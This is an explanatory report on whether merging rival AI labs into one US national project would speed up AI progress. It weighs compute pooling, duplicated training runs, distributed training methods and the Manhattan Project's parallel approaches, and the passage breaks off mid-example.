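# Would merging rival AI labs into one project speed up AI progress?

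## The argument for one merged project, and the argument against

A merged AI project is a proposed organisation that would combine the chips, researchers and data of several companies that now compete to build the most capable AI. Most versions of the proposal concern the United States and give the federal government some role, as owner or funder. Supporters often compare it with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. This report covers only whether combining the companies would make AI advance faster, though people also argue for and against such a project on other grounds, including national security and the danger of concentrated power.

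OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading AI developers are still separate companies, so evidence about merging them has to come from calculation, from mergers and state programmes in other industries, and from smaller combinations within the AI industry.

### What a lab needs to make progress

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. It needs compute, researchers, data and methods to improve them.

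Compute is the computing power available for training, testing and running models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Labs use different kinds of chip, so analysts often measure the total in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100. A lab must split its compute between several uses. Some goes to the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Some goes to the many smaller experiments that labs run beforehand to find out which ideas are worth building in, and this share is called experiment compute. Much of the rest serves users.

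AI now does part of the work of researchers, who choose experiments, write code and work out why runs go wrong. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI is speeding up development at both labs, dramatically at Anthropic. If that continues, AI running on the labs' chips will increasingly do the work of staff, and pooling chips will matter more relative to pooling people.

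Data includes text, code and images, much of it public. Some of the most useful data is private, such as the human feedback (ratings, corrections and demonstrations) that a lab uses to train a model's behaviour.

Methods are the techniques for turning all this into a model. Better methods raise a lab's algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. A method that halves the compute needed for some result helps about as much as doubling the number of chips. Unlike a chip, a method can be used simultaneously by every lab that knows it.

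### The case for merging

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of the idea in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or beats people at every mental task). He wrote that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and that the West would "bring together our best scientists" and "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips used to train and run AI). He expected the project to be closer to defence contracting than to nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the government, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

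Aschenbrenner presents the chapter as a forecast, but where he defends the project, he does so mainly for security rather than speed. He thinks private companies cannot stop China from stealing their models. He also wants the project to win a race, but he doesn't estimate how much faster a merged lab would go.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on relations with China, came nearer to an official plan. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI equipment to get a "DX rating", the top priority grade for defence orders, which would require suppliers to fill those orders before other work. Despite the name, the recommendation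 doesn't mention merging labs. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Several companies could hold such contracts and remain rivals, as aircraft makers do.

Neither document explains in any detail why one project should be faster than several. Nor does *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a scenario of government control and discusses how to reduce the risks. The case for speed consists of four claims, and it helps to consider them separately because any one can be wrong even if the others are right.

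The most concrete argument for merging is that a single project could do a bigger training run. Each lab can currently train only on the chips it owns or rents, while its rivals control many of the others. A merged project could pool these chips, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that consolidation alone would give the merged project four to five times the compute of the largest existing project, equivalent to about a year of ordinary growth.

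A merged project could also run more experiments than any of the old labs could. Its researchers would wait less for chips and could test ideas at sizes closer to the final model's, where the results are more trustworthy. But merging five labs with 100 units of compute each would still leave only 500 units in total. Any gain has to come from using the pooled 500 units for something that five separate lots of 100 could not do, or from wasting less compute.

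Advocates of a merger argue that it would reduce duplicated work. Several companies now pay separately for training runs that produce broadly similar models, and each debugs its own software. Suppose five equal labs each spend a fifth of their compute on a flagship run. Replacing the five runs with one run of the original size would free 16% of the combined compute for experiments. That is a useful saving, but advocates also claim that a merged project could do bigger runs, and a run five times as large would use up the whole saving. The project could have the bigger run, the extra experiments, or some of each, so advocates should not count both benefits in full.

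A merged project could also share methods and data. Suppose one lab has a trick that gets it 1.5 times as much out of its chips, and a rival has a different, equally effective trick. If the gains multiply, a lab that uses both gets 2.25 times as much. Aschenbrenner observes that labs now keep secret the kind of algorithmic ideas they were publishing a couple of years earlier, so a merged project should have some to pool. Private data might also combine, with one company's feedback data improving another's models. It is much less clear how well the tricks would combine, since two methods that fix the same weakness won't deliver both gains in full.

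### The case against

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the view that pooling all Western compute would, on its own, speed up AGI development. But it lists things that could cancel the gain. A centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic, fewer projects could mean less innovation, and China might try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson call the piece a rough research note and do not say which effect is larger. Their best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance, but they base that guess on concentration of power rather than speed.

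The objections that bear on speed come down to integration cost, parallel paths and diffusion.

Merged organisations lose time, staff and output while they combine their teams, tools and plans. They have to decide whose code to keep, whose chips run which jobs and which research leaders will report to a former rival. Some of the people who lose out in those decisions will leave. Aschenbrenner, who forecasts superintelligence by 2030, wants the government to start a couple of years early, partly so that there is time "to build a functioning merged lab". He also expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, which he justifies by the threat of espionage. He does not count these rules as a drag on research, though they would presumably slow it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, contains a similar warning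 that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

An online commenter replying to Hadshar and Davidson thought that management could matter more than compute. A lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging, code quality and research priorities, whose effects compound. On this view, a badly run project with ten times the budget may do worse than a well-run one. The commenter added that when several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace, whereas a single project's pace depends on whatever management it happens to have. One of the two authors tentatively agreed, but said a large enough compute advantage could change the answer.

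The selection point is statistically sound. If management quality were a random score from 0 to 100, the best of five labs would average about 83, while a single project would average 50. But a merged project need not be chosen at random, since a government could give all the labs' chips to the one with the best record and keep its managers in charge. On the budget claim, the commenter gave no example of an AI organisation wasting a tenfold advantage, and described the overall view as a gut feeling.

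Parallel paths are different approaches to the same problem, pursued at the same time because nobody knows which will work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, relies on this idea in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work, and that nationalisation would put officials in charge of choosing technical solutions. In a toy example where five labs each try a different method, and each method has an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 76%. A merged project that tries only one method has a 25% chance.

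A merged project could fund all five methods itself, and separate companies can all pursue the same one, so the question is whether a single management would keep funding approaches it thinks are probably wrong. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that teams inside one project might keep racing each other, which would preserve some of the variety. Thierer's objection also covers government equity stakes, but it is weaker there because a shareholder can own part of several labs without telling them what to research.

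Even without a merger, one lab's methods diffuse to its rivals through papers, staff moves, imitation or leaks. If a rival would have worked out a trick within six months anyway, pooling it gives the rival the trick at most six months sooner. Fast diffusion also strengthens the case for competition, because five labs can search in different directions and then all adopt what the luckiest one finds. The case for merging is stronger when diffusion is slow, because each lab spends longer rediscovering what another already knows.

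### Faster than what?

People who disagree about merging are often answering different questions.

One question is whether the best single project would get faster, which means comparing the merged project with the largest lab that went into it. The merged project would probably be faster once the disruption of merging is over, because it would have several times as many chips and more of everything else.

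A merged project could easily beat each of the labs that formed it without speeding up the frontier, which is the best AI that anybody has at a given date. To speed up the frontier, it would have to make faster progress than the labs would have made if they had stayed separate, learned from each other and let the best-run among them set the pace.

Pooling the labs' existing chips looks like a one-off gain, meaning a jump in capability that does not raise the later rate of progress. The merged project can do it only once, and afterwards its compute grows only as fast as it can get new chips. Pooling existing secrets has the same limit. For a lasting gain, the merged project would have to keep finding improvements faster than the separate labs would have.

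Extra effort tends to buy less than its share of speed. Researchers repeat each other's work, wait for results that they need before they can take the next step, and use up the most promising ideas first. The parallelisation penalty is the shortfall when doubling the research effort at one time less than doubles the rate of progress. For example, if the rate of progress grows as effort to the power 0.5, four times the effort gives twice the rate:

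4^0.5 = 2

The 0.5 is only an illustration, but it shows how much the gain from merging depends on how quickly discoveries spread between labs. Four equal labs that keep every secret from one another, each progressing at a rate of 1, would progress at a rate of 2 once merged. But if every discovery had already been reaching all four labs immediately, they would have been working as one effort of size four, at a rate of 2, and merging would not speed up their research. Real labs are somewhere in between, so the research gain in this example is between zero and a doubling, before subtracting any losses from integration.

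How long the gain takes to show depends on how much the merger disrupts work. Suppose merging the four secretive labs stops all progress for a year and doubles the rate from then on. Two years after the merger starts, the merged lab reaches the point where the separate labs would have been, and it pulls ahead after that. With a one-off gain, it would not pull ahead later. If the merger brings a jump worth a year of progress but loses a year to disruption, the merged lab stays level with where the separate labs would have been.

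How much the delay matters depends on how soon one expects the important developments. Hashim and colleagues report that some people estimate AI could be autonomously training more powerful successors by summer 2027. On that timetable, a merger that took two years to speed up research would come too late to bring that date forward. Someone who expects progress to take decades has much less reason to worry about a bad first year.

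### The political position in late 2026

American politicians and executives are openly discussing public ownership of AI companies, which is different from merging them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the government take 50% of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating a 5% public stake in each of the leading companies (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). President Trump has ruled out nationalisation. Asked in an interview about taking shares instead, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

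None of the official proposals and initiatives in this debate would merge the labs. Even under the Sanders plan, which would give the government half of several companies, those companies could go on competing. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, had no budget or statutory authority when Stan (2026) described it in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The November proposals from California and Representative Lori Trahan, which Hashim and colleagues summarise, would regulate the labs. The administration's plan for AI "national champions" would name more than two dozen separate companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*.

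## Combining the labs' chips: Epoch AI's estimate for a US national project

Berg and Ho wrote their article in July 2025 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and data going into AI. Only a sentence and a footnote cover the claim that consolidation alone is worth about a year. The article is mainly about a bigger project, in which the US government would pool the private sector's AI compute and also spend as large a share of national income on AI as it once spent on the Moon landings. Berg and Ho assumed the money and political support would be there, and asked how large a training run the chips and power supply would allow by the end of 2027.

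### Apollo-scale money

At the peak of the Apollo programme, the US spent about 0.8% of its GDP on NASA, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho suppose that the project spends this much for three years, with 80% going on hardware. An H100 does about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar it costs, and they expect chips to become 30% better value each year. They then assume a 100-day run in which the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical maximum speed, and double the result because training can use faster, less precise arithmetic:

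0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

As a check, Epoch AI also extrapolated Nvidia's sales. The US already had about $99 billion of AI hardware, and on the existing trend it would add about $230 billion a year. Epoch calculates that this would come to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. That looks a little high, since 27 million H100s would perform about 1.8 × 10^29 under the formula's assumptions. Epoch's headline figure is 2 × 10^29, about 500 times the largest training run at the time, xAI's Grok 3. Epoch thinks the project would get there about two years ahead of the ordinary trend.

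Berg and Ho attribute about one of those two years to consolidation. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows 16-fold in two years. Consolidation accounts for a factor of four or five, which leaves a factor of three or four for everything else.

Much of the second year also comes from concentrating compute, though on a scale that goes well beyond merging the labs. The project would add little new money, since its $244 billion a year is hardly more than the $230 billion that Epoch AI expected American buyers to spend anyway. It would mostly direct to one organisation the chips that would otherwise have gone to many companies, including companies that don't train frontier models, and then use nearly all of them for a single training run.

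AI industry spending has since passed the Apollo benchmark. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. Another $244 billion would add at most a quarter to that, equal to two or three months of growth, even if chipmakers could fill all the extra orders. They probably couldn't do so quickly. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. In the meantime, much of the money would raise prices or take chips away from other buyers.

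Berg and Ho themselves mention price effects and the danger that the project starts because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. They also point out that labs normally scale up in steps, doing smaller "derisking" runs before each big one. A project with 500 times the compute would still need time for those steps.

### The power figure

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City's average consumption. Their power estimate is much too low. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 watts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 30 GW.

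Most of the discrepancy arises because Berg and Ho multiply the power, as well as the number of operations, by a utilisation factor of 0.4. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum arithmetic that a training run achieves. It belongs in the estimate of how much training the chips can do, but a chip at 40% utilisation draws more than 40% of its maximum power because it spends much of the remaining time moving data. The site also needs enough capacity for peak demand. Without this factor, their figure becomes 18.5 GW.

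The rest of the gap is reasonable, because Berg and Ho assume that chips get 40% more energy-efficient every year and that the project buys most of its chips later than OpenAI did. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allow a rough check. Nvidia's GB200 needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment at the site, and matches the performance of 2.53 H100s, so it uses about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. The corrected 18.5 GW works out to about 690 watts per H100-equivalent, which is plausible for a fleet of mostly 2026 and 2027 chips. The original 7.4 GW works out to only 270 watts.

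The correction matters for a project on a single site. Berg and Ho argued that power would not be much of an obstacle because the US already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027. The project would need about twice that. The correction doesn't affect their estimate for merging alone, because the labs' existing chips already have power, though at many different sites.

### What the labs would have together

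Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives newer estimates of the compute that five American labs were using for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google TPU, some Nvidia |
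| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon Trainium (about half), Google TPU, Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Nvidia, some AMD |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Nvidia |
| Total | 6.13 million | | |

The figures vary in quality. Epoch derives OpenAI's from the power capacity the company has disclosed, and gets nearly the same answer from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. For Anthropic, Epoch relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. The DeepMind and Meta figures involve a good deal of guesswork about how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and other uses, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

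Together the five labs had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the time it would need to grow that much by itself is

log(3.5) / log(4) ≈ 0.9 years

or about eleven months. Epoch's rougher figures from May, with DeepMind at just under half of Google's 4 million, give a ratio of about 3.3 and a gain of ten months. Both ratios are a little below Berg and Ho's four to five, but their conclusion of about a year holds up well.

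Errors in the table don't change the answer much. If DeepMind's true figure is at the top of its range, DeepMind is the largest lab, the ratio falls to 2.8 and the gain falls to nine months. The growth rate matters about as much, because the faster the leading lab is already growing, the fewer months it gains by merging. At threefold growth, the same merger would gain it nearly fourteen months. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Because each dollar buys more computing power every year, threefold growth in spending is consistent with roughly fourfold growth in compute.

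Since this is a one-off gain, later growth would depend on getting new chips. The labs' computing power has recently grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which roughly tripled in 2025, because the labs have taken a larger share of that stock. They still use less than half of it, so their share can grow somewhat further. But a merged project would reach the same limit as five separate labs, at about the same time.

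The leading lab's share of compute may also grow without a merger. Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the market. OpenAI had about 28% of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025. If one lab's share reached 40%, merging would multiply its compute by only 2.5, and the gain would shrink to about eight months.

If the five labs' combined compute grows three- or fourfold a year, it will reach 27 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2027, at least six months before the national project would reach that level in Berg and Ho's scenario.

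Merging the labs would not give the project ownership of most of these chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, about eight times what OpenAI uses. A government that commandeered all of it would gain far more than eleven months, but it would take most of those chips from cloud customers, advertising systems and other users, so little of the extra gain would come from merging rival labs.

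### Customers and incompatible chips

Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If the other labs divided their compute similarly, a merged project that kept all the labs' customers might have only 3 million H100-equivalents for research and training. That would still be about 3.5 times the roughly 900,000 that OpenAI had for those purposes, so keeping the customers would not much change the number of months gained by merging.

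The project could free up chips for research by serving fewer customers. Serving none would double its research compute, equal to another six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. OpenAI could also do this without merging, but it doesn't because customers pay for the chips. A government could replace that revenue for one lab as well as for five.

Combining different types of chips is harder, because software tuned for Nvidia's chips needs substantial work before it runs well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta's lab together had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, assuming Meta's lab has the same mix of chips as Meta as a whole. Anthropic and DeepMind had perhaps another million at most. If the project could use only Nvidia chips for its largest run, it would have 1.8 to 2.4 times OpenAI's fleet, which is worth five to eight months rather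 than eleven.

That is probably too pessimistic, since the other chips could serve users. They make up between a third and a half of the pooled compute, and serving users would take about half of it anyway. The project would have to get its models working on several kinds of chip, but Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The mismatch between chips would take up engineering time, mostly in the first year, when the project would be trying to get its one-off gain.

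### One run across many sites

A merger would not make any data centre bigger, including SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So to do a training run several times larger than any existing lab could manage, the project would probably have to train one model on several sites at once.

The usual way to train one model across several sites is data parallelism. Each site has a copy of the model, processes part of a batch of training data, and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The sites then exchange and average these results, and all make the same update before starting the next batch. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

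Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) considers a much larger case, a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern US, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process. Exchanging the results would take less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Building the network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

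Epoch concludes that such a run is technically feasible, though companies would prefer a single campus if they could get the power. The main difficulties are getting permits for the fibre, having more components that can fail, and needing more complicated software. The design also assumes the same kind of chip at every site and locations chosen to suit the network, whereas a merged project would inherit sites that rival companies had chosen for their own reasons.

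Google researchers have been developing methods that need much less communication. In the original version, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without consulting the others. Then each compares its current parameters with those it had at the last exchange, and the sites average the differences:

shared change = average over all sites of (parameters at last exchange − parameters now)

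An optimiser, the rule for turning such differences into an update, uses this average to produce a new common model, and the sites continue training from it. If they exchange results every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times, which avoids peaks in traffic and lets training continue during the exchange.

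Both versions make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that removes most of this waiting. Once enough sites are ready, a central program collects their updates and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. This would help a project with millions of chips, where something is always broken. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a conventional run that could temporarily drop broken sections did useful work 40% of the time. Splitting the chips into 16 semi-independent groups raised this to 86%.

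The real tests were much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can roughly provide. In separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, models trained with this method averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The paper also reports combining two generations of TPU in one run without losing quality.

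This is good evidence that distance need not ruin a training run, but weaker evidence about a merged project's largest run. The team used thousands of real chips rather than millions, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, is more than 150 times as large as the 12-billion-parameter model. The team also combined only two generations of Google's own chip, which does not show that Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips could share a run. Others are working on unequal hardware, the subject of *HeLoCo* (2026). *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had mostly checked how well models trained with such methods predict text, and had done little testing on practical tasks after further training. The Decoupled DiLoCo team has since reported that its method does not harm later training.

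Some kinds of training hardly need these methods. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and labs also use models to write training data. The copies can do most of this work separately. As reinforcement learning and writing training data take up more of a lab's compute, it matters less whether the chips are in one place.

### Duplicated training runs

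*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of training released models with the companies' total spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of that went to final training runs. The shares at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. All three companies spent the rest on experiments, generating training data, and models they never released.

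Suppose five equal labs each have 100 units of research compute and spend 10 on final runs. Replacing the five sets of runs with one would free 40 of the 500 units, or 8%. The compute for everything else would rise from 450 units to 490, which is about three weeks' growth at fourfold a year. Even if each lab spent as large a share on final runs as MiniMax, the saving would equal only about eight weeks' growth. The 8% is a share of research compute, so if half of all compute serves users, the saving is 4% of the total.

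An earlier guess implies a much larger saving. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that a leading lab used 40% of its compute for training runs and only 4% or 5% for research experiments. On those numbers, ending duplication would free 32% of all compute. But Dean labels this part of the forecast exploratory, and his training category is broader than final runs because it includes attempts at the next generation of models. Denain and Wu worked from reported spending, so their figures are the better guide to final runs.

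Labs presumably duplicate experiments too, and this could matter more because experiments use most of the research compute. If all five labs spent 30% of their research compute on the same experiments, running them once would free 24% of the total. The 30% is invented, and the real overlap would be hard to measure from outside the labs.

The small share of research compute used for final runs also weakens the case for merging to do a bigger one. If OpenAI still uses about a tenth of its research compute for final runs, it could do a run 3.5 times as large by raising that share to about a third. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected the next flagship model to use more again. Still, a lab that leaves most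 of its research compute for other work evidently values that work highly, and a merged project would probably put much of its extra compute there too.

More compute for experiments would certainly help, because a project with 3.5 times as much could test more ideas at a large enough scale to get convincing results. But it might be less inclined to try unusual ideas. Epoch AI argues that a shortage of compute pushes smaller labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a lab with very large training runs has more to lose if a gamble fails and may keep using familiar methods.

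### Renting from a rival

Labs can already rent a rival's chips without merging. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes about two months. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents computing capacity to Google, and Google rents chips to Anthropic.

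These deals suggest that competing labs can still move chips to where they are more valuable, because a lab with a better use for a rival's chips can offer to pay for them. A merger could move chips between teams without a negotiation, and could combine all five fleets, which no rental has come close to doing. But renting lets a lab take over a working data centre without also taking on its rival's staff, code and customers. *The Arms Race Before the IPO* (Long Yue, 2026) reports a high price for this, with Anthropic due to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the deal is much easier to reverse than a merger.

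## The Manhattan Project: one owner, several competing methods

A merged project might back one research plan and drop the rest. The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of a single owner avoiding this, and American officials already invoke it. Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025.

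The US government owned the whole project, but it paid for several ways of making bomb material and more than one bomb design, and it needed most of them.

### Five routes to bomb material

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and behaves almost exactly like the rest chemically, so separating it depends on a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors, and nobody had built one when the project began. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium by 1941 and later studied 12 ways of extracting plutonium.

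In May 1942 the government was supporting five approaches to making bomb material and expected each to cost about $100 million, as Scherer writes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, thought all five looked equally promising. But he expected some to take six months or a year longer than others because of delays that nobody could foresee. He thought that dropping two or three of them at that point might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

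General Leslie Groves, who took charge that autumn, agreed. If one method was good and another promising, he wanted to build both, because time mattered more than money. He also had to plan without knowing how much material a bomb would need. When he asked the project's scientists in Chicago, they said they could estimate the amount only to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

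| Method | How it works | Cost to end of 1945 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25 plant) | Uranium gas seeps through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster | $512 million | Started producing in January 1945 |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12) | Magnets bend a beam of uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more tightly | $478 million | Did the final enrichment |
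| Thermal diffusion (S-50) | Lighter molecules drift towards the hot side of a column of liquid | $16 million | Added in 1944 as a first stage |
| Centrifuges | Spinning throws the heavier molecules outwards | No production plant | Cancelled in November 1942 |
| Plutonium reactors (Hanford) | Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium | $390 million | Supplied the test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb |

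The costs come from *The New World* (1962), an official history by Hewlett and Anderson. The three big plants each cost four or five times the 1942 estimate.

Forecasts of which method would win were no better. Scherer notes that the methods changed places in the ranking several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. A project that had backed only those two would have been left with K-25, which produced nothing until 1945, and with centrifuges, which engineers could not get to work in time. (Centrifuges later became the usual choice of poorer countries seeking a bomb.)

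### Joining the plants together

By the spring of 1944 neither gaseous diffusion nor electromagnetic separation was enriching uranium well enough. In June Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using a third method, thermal diffusion, to enrich the uranium slightly before the other plants brought it to bomb grade. The project's leaders had passed over thermal diffusion early on because it seemed less promising, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy.

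Groves gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. The new plant, S-50, ran on K-25's power supply. It raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.72% to a little under 0.9%, but that gave Y-12 a better starting material. K-25 also began feeding Y-12. By April 1945 the managers had confirmed the best order, with S-50 feeding K-25 and K-25 feeding Y-12.

Lenfle thinks combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route. He also argues that a project like this needs a powerful overall manager who can see how each method is doing and move people and material between them. This part of the history favours a merger most, because rival companies might not have sold half-enriched uranium to one another, or even have known that a competitor could use it.

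The plants were unusually easy to combine, however, because they all produced uranium, enriched to different levels. AI training methods don't share a common product like this, and two methods that work separately may not work when combined.

The rescue also depended on the Navy, which was outside the Manhattan Project. Thermal diffusion was available in 1944 because the Navy had its own budget and had not followed the project's judgement. If a single organisation had controlled all American uranium work, it might have closed down Abelson's research two years earlier.

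### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos studied three bomb designs from the start. In the gun design, ordinary explosives fire one piece of uranium or plutonium at another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. The implosion design surrounds a plutonium core with explosives that crush it evenly from all sides. The third design, the "Super", was a fusion bomb, which Oppenheimer knew would not be ready during the war.

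The gun method had first priority, since it built on long experience with artillery. Most of the effort went into a plutonium version, because the designers expected to adapt it easily for uranium if it worked. Oppenheimer put a small group on implosion as a backup.

In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Until then it had worked with tiny samples made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Atoms in the reactor plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as those in the cyclotron samples, releasing stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the scientists had confirmed that a plutonium gun would not work.

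That left them without a bomb design that could use their plutonium, and the separation plants could not yet supply enough uranium for the bomb they had designed. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. The work was very hard because nobody had ever used explosives to crush a metal core symmetrically, and the team did not settle the design until about February 1945. They tested it successfully on 16 July. A uranium gun bomb destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later, and an implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days after that.

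The small implosion group had been working for about a year when the plutonium gun design failed, and it had already produced important results, including ideas from the mathematician John von Neumann. Without that group, the laboratory would have had to start implosion research in mid-1944, and the device took another year to finish even with the head start and the whole laboratory's support. The plutonium bomb would probably have come much later, though the uranium bomb would still have been possible.

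Oppenheimer stopped work on the plutonium gun in July 1944 because of the new measurements. He thought they might be wrong, so for the next month he kept the people and equipment available in case the laboratory needed to restart the work.

### When parallel development pays

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, used the bomb project as an example in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He advised the US Air Force to pursue several approaches when it wanted a large technical advance, could not tell which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system. Under those conditions, duplicating early work may cost less than committing to the wrong design.

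Scherer explains the numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good, with a 40% chance, or poor, with a 60% chance. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one, and otherwise finishes a poor one. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is

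10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90

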